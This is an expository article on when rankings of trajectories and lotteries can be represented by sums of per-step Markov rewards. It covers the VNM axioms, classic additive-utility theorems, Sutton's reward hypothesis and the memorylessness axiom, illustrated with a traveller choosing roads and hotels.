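# When preferences over trajectories can be written as a sum of per-step rewards

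## Trajectories, lotteries and expected utility

In decision theory and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, a reward is a number assigned to one step of behaviour. The rewards in a sequence of steps add up to a score for the whole sequence, and a higher score means a better sequence. It is harder to start with a ranking of whole sequences, and of gambles between them, and find per-step rewards whose totals reproduce it. This is possible for some rankings and provably impossible for others, depending on whether the ranking satisfies a few conditions, or axioms.

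Economists have asked when preferences over streams of consumption can be written as a sum of per-step rewards, and computer scientists have asked the same about the goals they give learning agents. Many practical methods depend on the answer. If only the total reward matters, an agent can find its best plan by working backwards from the last step (dynamic programming) and needs no record of the rewards it has already collected.

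### States, transitions and trajectories

One small example is enough for most purposes. A traveller drives from home to a town by the scenic road or the motorway, then spends the night in a good hotel or a poor one.

A *state* is the situation at one moment. The traveller's states are home, town, good hotel and poor hotel. An *action* is what the agent does in a state, such as taking a road or booking a room. A *transition* t = (s, a, s′) is one step, made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The traveller's world has four transitions, one for each road and one for each hotel. A *trajectory* τ is a finite sequence of transitions, each starting where the last one ended. "Scenic road, then good hotel" is a trajectory, and so is the drive alone. A night in the hotel followed by the motorway is not, because the motorway starts at home. The *concatenation* τ·τ′ is τ followed by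 τ′, and is defined only when τ′ starts where τ ends. Each state also has an *empty trajectory* ε, which contains no transitions and leaves a trajectory unchanged when joined to it, just as adding zero leaves a number unchanged.

A *controlled Markov process* describes the agent's environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Adding rewards to the process gives a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, the probabilities affect the ranking of trajectories only by determining which trajectories can occur. For example, the traveller can still prefer the good hotel after learning that it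 seldom has rooms.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form it assigns probabilities to the available actions on the basis of the whole trajectory so far, so a policy can use the past and can also randomise. Following a policy in a controlled Markov process produces a *lottery*, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. Suppose that the traveller tosses a fair coin for the road, then books the good hotel if she came by the scenic road and the poor one if she came by the motorway. Her lottery is

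½(scenic-good) + ½(motorway-poor),

where the plus sign mixes the two trips and does not add them. A policy that depended only on the current state could not produce this lottery, since in town it would have to treat both arrivals alike.

By convention, a lottery whose prizes are lotteries reduces to a single lottery by multiplying the probabilities through. For a trajectory τ and a lottery L, τ·L denotes the lottery that puts τ before each trajectory L might yield and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, consider only lotteries with finitely many possible trajectories, which avoids problems with infinite expectations.

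A *reward* assigns a number r(t) to each transition t. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, either plain, r(t₁) + r(t₂) + … + r(tₙ), or discounted, r(t₁) + γr(t₂) + γ²r(t₃) + …, where a factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. A reward that depends only on the current transition is a *Markov reward*.

### The four axioms

L ≿ M means that the agent likes the lottery L at least as much as M, L ≻ M that it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M that it is indifferent. A trajectory that is certain to happen counts as a lottery with a single prize. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions on such a ranking, called the VNM axioms. The versions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) and differ slightly from the 1944 versions.

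*Completeness* requires that L ≿ M or M ≿ L for all lotteries L and M. The traveller must be able to compare the scenic road and a poor hotel with the motorway and a good one, though she may be indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the difference between indifference and incomparability. A person who is equally happy with an apple and a banana has compared the two, whereas some philosophers hold that virtues such as justice and mercy cannot be compared at all.

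*Transitivity.* If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N, which rules out circular rankings. If she likes scenic-good at least as well as scenic-poor, and scenic-poor at least as well as motorway-good, then she likes scenic-good at least as well as motorway-good.

*Independence.* For all lotteries L, M and N and every probability p above 0 and up to 1, L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N. Suppose the traveller prefers scenic-good to motorway-good, but her car will fail to start with probability one half, in which case she stays at home whatever she has planned. The chance of staying at home gives her no reason to switch her plan to the motorway. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that chance has already decided between the two branches, but the agent can't see the result. On the branch with N the choice makes no difference, and on the other branch the agent would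 want whichever of L and M it prefers. Later arguments rely heavily on a consequence of this axiom, which is that an agent can swap any prize in a lottery for another it likes equally well and like the lottery just as much as before.

*Continuity* requires that if L ≿ M ≿ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ~ M for some probability p. If the traveller likes scenic-good best and motorway-poor least, with scenic-poor somewhere between, then some gamble between scenic-good and motorway-poor is exactly as good to her as getting scenic-poor for certain. The axiom rules out a trip so bad that she would give up a sure improvement to avoid even the smallest chance of it.

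All four have their critics, and completeness and continuity in particular come under strain when an agent has several objectives.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* u, giving each trajectory a number, such that

L ≿ M exactly when Σ p(τ)u(τ) ≥ Σ q(τ)u(τ),

where p(τ) and q(τ) are the probabilities of the trajectory τ under L and under M. The agent, in other words, ranks lotteries by expected utility. The function u is unique *up to positive affine transformation*: if u represents the ranking, then so does au + b for any a > 0 and any b, and no other function does so by its expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this with temperature, where multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 turns Celsius into Fahrenheit. Zero and the size of a degree are conventions. It follows that "this trip has twice the utility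 of that one" has no content, while "the step from the worst trip to the middle one is twice the step from the middle one to the best" does, because ratios of differences come out the same on every scale.

### Building a utility from break-even probabilities

The usual proof of the theorem also shows how to find the utilities. Suppose a traveller ranks the four trips, from best to worst, as scenic-good, scenic-poor, motorway-good and motorway-poor. The best trip gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent between having scenic-poor for certain and some gamble between the best and worst trips. If that gamble gives a 2/5 chance of the best trip, then scenic-poor has utility 2/5. Suppose the same method gives motorway-good a utility of 1/5. The theorem permits multiplying all the utilities by five, which gives 5, 2, 1 and 0.

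Expectations of these numbers rank all the other lotteries correctly, and an even chance of scenic-poor and motorway-good shows why. By independence, she can replace each of the two trips with its break-even gamble, which leaves a single gamble between the best trip and the worst. The chance of the best is ½ × 2/5 + ½ × 1/5 = 3/10, which is also the lottery's expected utility on the 0-to-1 scale. Every lottery over the four trips can be reduced in this way to a gamble between the best and the worst, with the chance of the best equal to the lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that a greater chance of the best is better, so she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

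The method also works when the set of trajectories has no best or worst member, as can happen if trips may be arbitrarily long. Any two trajectories B ≻ W can be assigned utilities 1 and 0, respectively. If a trajectory x is better than B, then u(x) = 1/p, where p is the probability at which px + (1 − p)W ~ B. If x is worse than W, then u(x) = −p/(1 − p), where p is the probability at which pB + (1 − p)x ~ W.

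A second traveller may rank the four trips in the same order but have different break-even points, say 2/3 and 1/3, which give the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0. The two travellers make the same choices when the outcomes are certain, but they choose differently between scenic-poor and a fair coin flip between the best and worst trips. Scenic-poor has utility 2 for both. The coin flip has expected utility 2.5 for the first traveller, who takes it, and 1.5 for the second, who declines it. The theory therefore needs preferences over gambles, even when nobody intends to gamble, because the order of the trips alone doesn't determine the spacing of their utilities.

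### What the theorem leaves out

This construction ignores the internal structure of trajectories. Scenic-good and scenic-poor share a road, but the VNM axioms treat them as two unrelated prizes. Each trajectory has its own utility, which doesn't constrain the utility of any other. With two options at each of twenty stages, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 complete trajectories, and each one's utility must be found separately. If utility were a sum of Markov rewards, and the two options at each stage led to the same next state, forty numbers would be enough.

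Under the VNM axioms alone, an agent may also need to know how it reached its present state before it can decide what to do next, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show with an example much like the traveller's. This can happen even in a Markov world, because the agent's preferences need not be Markov. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, starts from the same difficulty, which is that in the worst case the "state" a planner needs is the entire history.

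Any utility can still be written as a sum if each transition t that follows a trajectory τ gets the reward u(τ·t) − u(τ), the change in utility from adding that step. When these rewards are added along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole trajectory minus that of the empty one. Bowling and colleagues note this but set it aside. The reward for a night in the good hotel may now depend on the road taken there, and in a longer trajectory on everything that happened before, so computing it requires a complete memory of the past. The question is therefore substantive only for Markov rewards, which give the hotel the same number regardless of the road. For a utility to be a sum of Markov rewards, the ranking has to satisfy more than the VNM axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add three axioms, memorylessness, additivity and path-obliviousness, each stricter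 than the one before, and derive the corresponding form of utility for each.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, prompted this recent work with a claim known as the *reward hypothesis*. He proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected value of the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. Researchers often take something like this hypothesis for granted. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), for example, uses a discounted return to represent a designer's preferences between trajectories and between distributions over them.

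The hypothesis is incomplete as a mathematical statement because it does not specify what a goal is. It is trivially true if the goal is to follow one particular policy that picks a definite action in each state, since a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other is enough, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh remark. They instead take a goal to be a ranking of lotteries over trajectories. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), who began the systematic study of the hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered orderings of policies and found some that no Markov reward can express. Bowling and colleagues considered rankings of lotteries over sequences of observations and actions, and looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* rejects the hypothesis outright, based on tasks that involve several objectives, aversion to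 risk, or what might have happened. Both sides accept that some rankings have no Markov reward, and disagree only about whether those rankings count against the hypothesis or show the conditions under which it holds.

The preference may belong to the agent that acts, or to a designer who gives the agent rewards so that it will act in a certain way. The axioms apply in both cases, but Bowling and colleagues treat them separately because a designer may observe things that the agent does not.

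The current framing comes from Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They borrow the distinction between an expression's form and its meaning from linguistics and apply it to rewards. A reward of "7" means nothing by itself. Rewards are a notation for preferences, and even a full list of them expresses no preference until there is a rule for combining them. For example, under plain sums, their reward sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 is better than 3, 0, 0, 0, at 5 against 3. With a discount factor of one half, the first comes to 2 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2 and the second remains 3, so the second is better.

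Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the preferences, and neither does adding a constant to the utility of every trajectory. Adding a constant to every reward, however, can change them. For example, a traveller who is indifferent between staying at home (no steps, total 0) and a drive with reward 0 will prefer the drive once every step earns an extra 1. It is therefore convenient to fix u(ε) = 0, which leaves only the scale of the rewards free.

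### Four utilities for one traveller

On this view, a reward function is a notation, and a ranking "has" one if a sum of per-step rewards can express it. The traveller's two roads and two hotels are enough to show the main cases. Each row below gives a utility function over the four complete trips, and each represents a different set of preferences.

| Preferences | Scenic-good | Scenic-poor | Motorway-good | Motorway-poor |
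|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Memoryless only | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| History-dependent | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Path-oblivious | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four satisfy the VNM axioms, as does any assignment of numbers when the agent ranks lotteries by expected value. Later sections explain how they differ.

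## Independence between the parts of an outcome: the older theory of additive utility

Economists and decision analysts studied sums of utilities long before anyone applied them to trajectories. They represented each outcome as a list (x₁, …, xₙ), such as a person's consumption in each of n years, or the cost and completion time of a bridge. They assumed that every combination of values was possible, which makes the set of outcomes a *product set*. On such a set, a utility is *additive* if u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ), where each part has its own function uᵢ.

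Three different conditions in this literature are called independence. All three concern the parts of an outcome, unlike the VNM independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.

A group of parts is *preferentially independent* if the ranking of sure outcomes that differ only in that group does not depend on the fixed levels of the other parts. A diner who likes variety violates this condition, because her choice between steak and chicken tonight depends on what she ate yesterday. If every group of parts is preferentially independent, preferences satisfy *mutual* preferential independence.

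A part of an outcome, or a group of parts, has *utility independence* if the ranking of lotteries over it, with the other parts held fixed, does not depend on the levels of those other parts. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) introduced the condition. A sure value is a special case of a lottery, so a part that has utility independence also has preferential independence.

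*Additive independence* requires indifference between any two lotteries over whole outcomes that give each part the same probabilities, however they pair the parts. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, illustrates it with incomes over two years. Lottery P gives an even chance of $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both. Lottery Q gives an even chance of $5,000 and then $100,000, or the reverse. Each year has an even chance of each income under both lotteries, so additive independence requires indifference between them. Fishburn suspects that many people would prefer Q, which guarantees $100,000 in one of the two years.

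### Sums for sure outcomes

The central theorem on sure outcomes comes from a 1960 paper by the economist Gerard Debreu, reprinted as Debreu (2013), *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Suppose that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that each part varies over a connected range, such as an interval of incomes. Suppose also that at least three parts are *essential*, meaning that a change in that part alone sometimes affects the ranking. If mutual preferential independence holds, there are continuous functions v₁, …, vₙ such that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when its total v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) is at least as large. The only other continuous solutions come from multiplying all the functions by the same positive number and adding a separate constant to each.

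For two parts, preferential independence isn't enough. Consider someone who values consumption of x this year and y next year at x + y + min(x, y), the total plus the smaller of the two amounts. More in either year is always better, so preferential independence holds. She is indifferent between (0, 4) and (1, 2), which both have value 4, and between (1, 8) and (3, 4), which both have value 10. If a sum f(x) + g(y) represented her ranking, then

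f(0) + g(4) = f(1) + g(2) and f(1) + g(8) = f(3) + g(4).

Adding these equations and cancelling f(1) and g(4) leaves f(0) + g(8) = f(3) + g(2), so she would have to be indifferent between (0, 8) and (3, 2). But their values are 8 and 7, so no sum represents her ranking.

She violates the *Thomsen condition*: if (a, q) ~ (b, p) and (b, r) ~ (c, q), then (a, r) ~ (c, p). Replacing ~ with ≿ gives *double cancellation*. Fishburn's version of Debreu's theorem for two parts assumes double cancellation, continuity, and connected ranges.

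The construction of the scale shows what the condition does. It starts from an outcome (x₀, y₀) and a better level x₁ of the first part. Let y₁ be the level of the second part for which (x₀, y₁) ~ (x₁, y₀). The steps from x₀ to x₁ and from y₀ to y₁ then each count as one unit. Next, let x₂ and y₂ be the levels for which (x₂, y₀) and (x₀, y₂) are both as good as (x₁, y₁), and count each as two units. The scale is consistent only if other combinations with equal totals are also equally good. For example, (x₂, y₁) and (x₁, y₂) both total three units, so they must be equally good. The Thomsen condition guarantees this, since (x₂, y₀) ~ (x₀, y₂) and (x₀, y₁) ~ (x₁, y₀). Repeating the process extends the scale, and repeatedly halving the unit fills in the levels between.

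A third part makes the extra condition unnecessary, because preferential independence then implies it. Suppose that (a, q) ~ (b, p) and (b, r) ~ (c, q) when the third part is at level s. Choose a level t for which (a, q, s) ~ (b, q, t), so that moving the third part from s to t exactly makes up for moving the first from a to b. Then:

- (a, r, s) ~ (b, r, t), because the trade between the first and third parts doesn't depend on the second;
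- (b, r, t) ~ (c, q, t), because the trade between the first and second parts doesn't depend on the third;
- (c, q, t) ~ (c, p, s), because (b, q, t) ~ (a, q, s) ~ (b, p, s), and this trade between the second and third parts doesn't depend on the first.

Therefore (a, r, s) ~ (c, p, s), which is the Thomsen condition. A compensating level t may not exist when the steps are large, so Debreu proves the result for small steps and then extends it.

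The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that checking a few groups of parts is enough to establish preferential independence for all of them. If two overlapping groups are preferentially independent, and neither contains the other, then under mild conditions their union, their overlap and the part of each group outside the overlap are preferentially independent too. For consumption over twenty years, if the nineteen pairs of neighbouring years are preferentially independent, so are the other million or so groups.

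These results depend on parts that vary finely enough for one change to offset another. Luce and Tukey's algebraic version of the theory assumes such offsets directly and does not require continuity. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, argues that the algebraic approach is better. But Gonzales points out that the standard theories require offsets in every part, which excludes applications with discrete variables. He also gives an example in which only two parts allow offsets and the Thomsen condition fails despite independence. When the number of outcomes is finite, Fishburn's theorem requires a family of cancellation conditions that compare increasingly long sequences of outcomes. He recommends testing them by deliberately looking for a violation.

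### From sure outcomes to gambles

Debreu's functions v₁, …, vₙ represent choices between sure outcomes. A VNM utility u has to rank the sure outcomes in the same order, so u = f(v₁ + … + vₙ) for some increasing function f. Choices between sure outcomes don't determine f any further, and if f is curved, u need not be a sum.

Suppose two people both rank sure incomes over two years by their total, x + y, where x and y are the incomes in the first and second years, in thousands of dollars. One has the VNM utility x + y and the other has √(x + y). Lottery P gives a total of 10 or 200 with equal chances, and lottery Q gives a total of 105 for certain. The first person is indifferent between them, because both have an expected utility of 105. The second strictly prefers Q, because its expected utility is √105 ≈ 10.25, while that of P is (√10 + √200)/2 ≈ 8.65.

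No other choice of functions u₁ and u₂ makes her expected utility additive. Under any sum u₁(x) + u₂(y), the expected utility of both P and Q is

½[u₁(5) + u₁(100) + u₂(5) + u₂(100)],

which would make her indifferent. Her ranking of sure outcomes is therefore additive in Debreu's sense, while her ranking of lotteries is not additive at all.

Her preferences also violate utility independence. With no income in the first year, she prefers a sure 30 in the second year to a coin flip between 0 and 100, because the sure income has a utility of √30 ≈ 5.48 and the coin flip has an expected utility of 5. With an income of 100 in the first year, she prefers the coin flip, because its expected utility is now about 12.07 and the utility of the sure income is √130 ≈ 11.40.

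Utility independence can hold without additive independence. If u = xy and incomes are positive, fixing the income in one year multiplies the expected utility of every lottery over the other year's income by the same positive constant, so the ranking of those lotteries never changes. But P has expected utility (25 + 10,000)/2 = 5,012.5 and Q has expected utility 500, so a person with this utility function strictly prefers P, and additive independence fails. The utility log x + log y ranks sure incomes in the same order as xy, but it makes P and Q equally good.

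| VNM utility | Sure outcomes ranked by a sum | Utility independence | Additive independence | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indifferent |
| log x + log y | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indifferent |
| xy | Yes | Yes | No | P |
| √(x + y) | Yes | No | No | Q |

### Additive and multiplicative expected utility

Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) defined independence in terms of gambles because, according to Fishburn, there was no satisfactory definition of this kind, even though many procedures for rating people and products relied on independence. The 1970 version of his theorem states that a VNM utility on a product set is additive if and only if the agent is indifferent between any two even-chance gambles in which each value of each part has the same probability in both, so there is no need to check more complicated lotteries separately.

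The proof for two parts is short. Fix a reference outcome (x₀, y₀) and set its utility to 0. For any x and y, the gambles ½(x, y) + ½(x₀, y₀) and ½(x, y₀) + ½(x₀, y) give each part the same probabilities, so the agent is indifferent between them. Therefore

u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y).

Since u(x₀, y₀) = 0, u is the sum of u₁(x) = u(x, y₀) and u₂(y) = u(x₀, y). With more parts, the same step separates them one at a time. The proof also shows that the condition can be tested using a single reference outcome. In Fishburn's bridge example, the reference is a cost of $100 million and a completion time of four years, so the planner need only consider gambles that swap other costs or completion times with those reference values.

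Utility independence gives a slightly wider class of functions. With the others fixed, each part has its own VNM utility, and changing the fixed levels leaves the ranking of lotteries over that part unchanged. By the uniqueness part of the VNM theorem, the change can only stretch the utility and shift it. If both of two parts are utility independent, this means that

u(x, y) = u₂(y) + h(y)u₁(x) and u(x, y) = u₁(x) + g(x)u₂(y),

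where h and g are positive and u₁ and u₂ are as before. Setting the two expressions equal gives (h(y) − 1)u₁(x) = (g(x) − 1)u₂(y). Dividing by u₁(x)u₂(y), where neither is zero, leaves a function of y alone on one side and a function of x alone on the other. Both sides must therefore equal some constant k, and so

u(x, y) = u₁(x) + u₂(y) + k·u₁(x)u₂(y).

If k = 0, the utility is additive. Otherwise it is *multiplicative*, because 1 + ku = (1 + ku₁)(1 + ku₂). For example, let u = xy, with both reference incomes equal to 1. Subtracting 1 from the utility gives xy − 1 = (x − 1) + (y − 1) + (x − 1)(y − 1), so k = 1.

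The general theorem covers outcomes with three or more parts. If every group of parts is utility independent of the rest, then u is either a sum or satisfies 1 + ku = (1 + ku₁)(1 + ku₂)…(1 + kuₙ). Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) reduced the number of assumptions to one per part, each about trade-offs between two parts or lotteries over a single part. Keeney applied the result to a six-part decision about Mexico City's airport. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) made the theorem a standard tool of decision analysis.

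The sign of k shows whether the agent prefers good outcomes to be paired with other good outcomes. In the income example, if more income is better in both years, P has a higher expected utility than Q when k is positive and a lower one when k is negative. Given utility independence, an agent who is indifferent between P and Q must therefore have k = 0, so this one comparison is enough to test whether the utility is additive. Exponential utility of a total is a multiplicative case with k ≠ 0.

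Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, allowed the fixed parts of an outcome to reverse a ranking as well as preserve it. They found that a utility with neither an upper nor a lower bound must either be additive or involve such reversals. A multiplicative utility without reversals is always bounded on one side, because every factor 1 + kuᵢ in the product formula is positive, which makes 1 + ku positive too. So u must be greater than −1/k when k is positive and less than −1/k when k is negative.

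### Koopmans and the passage of time

These theorems give each part of an outcome its own utility function, so when the parts are years, u₂ may have nothing in common with u₁. The economist Tjalling Koopmans connected one year to the next for infinite consumption programs x = (x₁, x₂, …). In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he derived a preference for earlier satisfaction, at least for broad classes of programs, from postulates that do not assume it.

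The most important postulate is *stationarity*. Let αx be the program that starts with consumption α and then follows x, one period later. In the form used by Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, stationarity requires that

αx ≿ αy exactly when x ≿ y,

for every consumption α and all programs x and y. An agent can drop a shared first period and bring everything else forward without changing the ranking.

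Koopmans also assumed that the ranking of first-period consumption doesn't depend on what follows. The utility U of a program then depends on its first period only through some number u(x₁). It depends on the rest only through the position of the rest in the agent's ranking, which by stationarity is the position it would have if it started today. The result is *recursive utility*:

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …)),

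where V increases in both arguments.

This need not be a discounted sum. Suppose each day is a fast, a modest meal or a feast, worth 0, 0.4 and 1 respectively. A fast or a modest meal halves the value of everything after it, and a feast cuts that value to a quarter. Stationarity holds because a shared first day multiplies the value of both futures by the same positive number and adds the same amount to each. If every later day is a fast, a fast and then a feast is worth 0.5, which beats the 0.4 for a modest meal and then a fast. If the third day is a feast and fasts follow it, the values become 0.625 and 0.65, so the order reverses. The trade-off between the first two days therefore depends on the third, which can't happen in a discounted sum.

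A discounted sum requires one more kind of separability. Bleichrodt and colleagues use *initial-tradeoff independence*, under which the ranking of consumption in the first two periods doesn't depend on later consumption. Stationarity carries this property forward to every pair of neighbouring periods, and Gorman's result extends it to larger groups. Debreu's theorem then gives a sum, with a function uₜ for each period. By stationarity, the functions for periods 2, 3, … represent the same ranking as those for periods 1, 2, …, and since such functions are nearly unique, each must be the previous one times a fixed positive number ρ, plus a constant. Without the constants, which don't affect the ranking, the total is

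u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

Fishburn proves a version for a finite number of periods, at least three, in which ρ can be any positive number, so later periods may count for more than earlier ones. For endless programs, Bleichrodt and colleagues obtain ρ < 1. They add conditions to ensure that the sum is finite and that a sufficiently distant future has little effect. They also correct a flaw in Koopmans's treatment, where applying the axioms to all programs unintentionally forced the utility function to be bounded.

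Koopmans's theory is about programs whose outcomes are certain, and his U is ordinal, as HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* emphasises. Like Debreu's theorem, the theory does not determine attitudes to gambles. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) notes that most axiomatic defences of discounting are also restricted to certain outcomes. It adds that mutual independence rules out cases where consumption in one period changes the value of consumption in another. Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's postulates to lotteries and obtained stronger conclusions about impatience, including a bound on the discount factor.

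### Why trajectories are different

These theorems require the set of outcomes to be a product set. The traveller's complete trips form one, because both roads lead to the same town and both hotels are available there. Trajectories treated as lists of transitions generally do not, because each step must start where the last one ended, so the theorems cannot generally be applied to them directly. Her four transitions make sixteen ordered pairs, but only the four that consist of a road followed by a hotel are trajectories.

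The proofs above repeatedly change one part of an outcome and keep the others fixed. In a trajectory, replacing a middle step with one that ends in a different state may make the remaining steps impossible. Fishburn's comparison has the same difficulty, since the first half of one trajectory followed by the second half of another may not be a trajectory.

With combinations missing, even-chance gambles can fail to detect a violation of additivity. Suppose that there are three roads and three hotels. Road 1 gives access to hotels A and B, road 2 to B and C, and road 3 to C and A. No two roads share two hotels, so there are no two different even-chance gambles with the same probabilities for each road and each hotel, and Fishburn's condition holds automatically. Now give the trip 1A a utility of 1 and the other five trips a utility of 0. If utility were a sum of a number for the road and a number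 for the hotel, then

u(1A) + u(2B) + u(3C) = u(1B) + u(2C) + u(3A),

because each side contains every road and every hotel once. But the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. To expose the failure, one has to compare lotteries with three equally likely trips. Fishburn shows that for a finite set of outcomes with missing combinations, full additive independence, with arbitrary probabilities, is enough for an additive utility. Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, extended Debreu's theorem to some incomplete product sets too, but they required open, connected sets, and trajectories through discrete states do not form one.

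Even a sum over positions in a list would not have to be a sum of Markov rewards, because the product theorems allow a different function for each position, whereas a Markov reward gives a transition the same number whether it comes first or fifth. Trajectories also vary in length. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that they need stronger axioms than those of the older theory. They state their axioms in terms of joining trajectories, so that every comparison joins a past only to futures that can follow it. They note that the weakest of these axioms, memorylessness, resembles Koopmans's stationarity.

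## Memorylessness: ignoring the past when ranking futures

The weakest of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's three axioms, *memorylessness*, requires that a shared past never change the ranking of possible futures. Let τ be any trajectory that ends in a state s, and let L and M be any lotteries over trajectories that start from s. Then

τ·L ≿ τ·M exactly when L ≿ M.

If the traveller prefers the good hotel to the poor one when her trip begins in town, she must also prefer it after taking either the scenic road or the motorway.

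### From the axiom to a formula

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that a ranking satisfies the VNM axioms and memorylessness if and only if it has an expected utility with u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where m(t) > 0,

for every transition t and every trajectory τ that can follow it. The number r(t) is a reward. The *reward multiplier* m(t) is the factor by which t scales the utility of everything after it. A utility of this form is an *affine-reward utility*.

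The proof from the axioms to the formula has five steps.

1. The VNM theorem supplies a utility u, and subtracting a constant makes u(ε) = 0. One constant is enough for every state because the theorem treats all the empty trajectories as a single outcome.
2. Take a transition t that ends in state s′. For each lottery L that starts from s′, let v(L) = u(t·L). Putting t in front of L leaves its probabilities unchanged, so v(L) is an expected value, just as u(L) is.
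3. By memorylessness, v(L) ≥ v(M) exactly when u(L) ≥ u(M). So u and v are two expected utilities for the same ranking of the futures from s′.
4. Two such utilities differ by a positive affine map. To see why, choose futures B ≻ W. If a future x lies between them, continuity gives a probability c with x ~ cB + (1 − c)W. Therefore u(x) − u(W) = c[u(B) − u(W)] and v(x) − v(W) = c[v(B) − v(W)]. Eliminating c gives v(x) − v(W) = m[u(x) − u(W)], where m = [v(B) − v(W)]/[u(B) − u(W)]. Both differences in this fraction are positive, so m is too.
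5. Setting x = ε shows that the constant term is v(ε) = u(t). So v(x) = u(t) + m·u(x), which is the formula with r(t) = u(t) and m(t) = m.

Bowling and colleagues use a best and a worst future in step 4. If these don't exist, the gambles used earlier for trajectories better than B or worse than W give the same m. If the agent is indifferent among all futures from s′, they all have utility 0, and the formula holds with any multiplier.

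For the other direction, applying the formula repeatedly gives u(τ·L) = u(τ) + m(τ)u(L), where m(τ) is the product of the multipliers along τ. Since m(τ) is positive, a shared past can shift and stretch the utilities of the futures but can't reorder them. For three steps, the formula becomes

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃).

This is a plain sum if every multiplier is 1, and a discounted sum if every multiplier is the same γ.

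The rewards are unique apart from their common scale, because r(t) is the utility of t on its own. The multipliers are ratios of utility differences, so the scale doesn't affect them. But if no possible future matters to the agent after a transition, that transition's multiplier can be any positive number. In the earlier example with twenty stages, the formula needs eighty numbers, twice as many as a plain sum.

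### The traveller's multipliers

One of the four travellers gave scenic-good, scenic-poor, motorway-good and motorway-poor the utilities 5, 2, 1 and 0. The axiom also covers incomplete trips, so suppose a night in the good hotel has utility 1 on its own, while a night in the poor hotel and a drive on the motorway each have utility 0. Scenic-poor then has utility r + m × 0 = 2, so the scenic road has reward 2. Scenic-good has utility 2 + m × 1 = 5, so the road's multiplier is 3. The same calculation gives the motorway a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Moving from the poor hotel to the good one therefore adds 3 to the utility after the scenic road but only 1 after the motorway, which is impossible in a plain sum.

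With only two hotels, the axiom requires little more than that she prefer the same one after both roads. A third hotel shows why the axiom has to cover lotteries. Suppose a middling hotel has utility 0.5 after the motorway, so she is indifferent between it and a coin flip between the other two. The formula then gives it a utility of 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 after the scenic road. If its utility there were 4 instead, she would still rank the three hotels in the same order after both roads. But she would violate memorylessness, because after the scenic road she would prefer the middling hotel to the coin flip, which is worth 3.5.

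The traveller with utilities 2, 3, 1 and 0 violates the axiom more plainly. She wants one treat per trip, so she prefers the poor hotel after the scenic road and the good hotel after the motorway. Under the axiom, the first preference means she must prefer the poor hotel when she starts in town, and the second means she must prefer the good one. To fit the formula, one of the two roads would need a negative multiplier.

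### Independence in one direction

In the older theory's terms, memorylessness means that the future is utility independent of the past, but the past need not be utility independent of the future. In one example, the scenic road has reward 2 and multiplier 1, the motorway has reward 0 and multiplier 5, and the good and poor hotels have rewards 2 and 1. The scenic road is better than the motorway on its own, by 2 to 0, but the motorway is better when a night in the poor hotel follows, by 5 to 3. Even the scenic road followed by the good hotel has a utility of 4, less than the 5 for the motorway followed by the poor hotel, although the scenic road and the good hotel are each better on their own. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that their axiom leaves such comparisons open.

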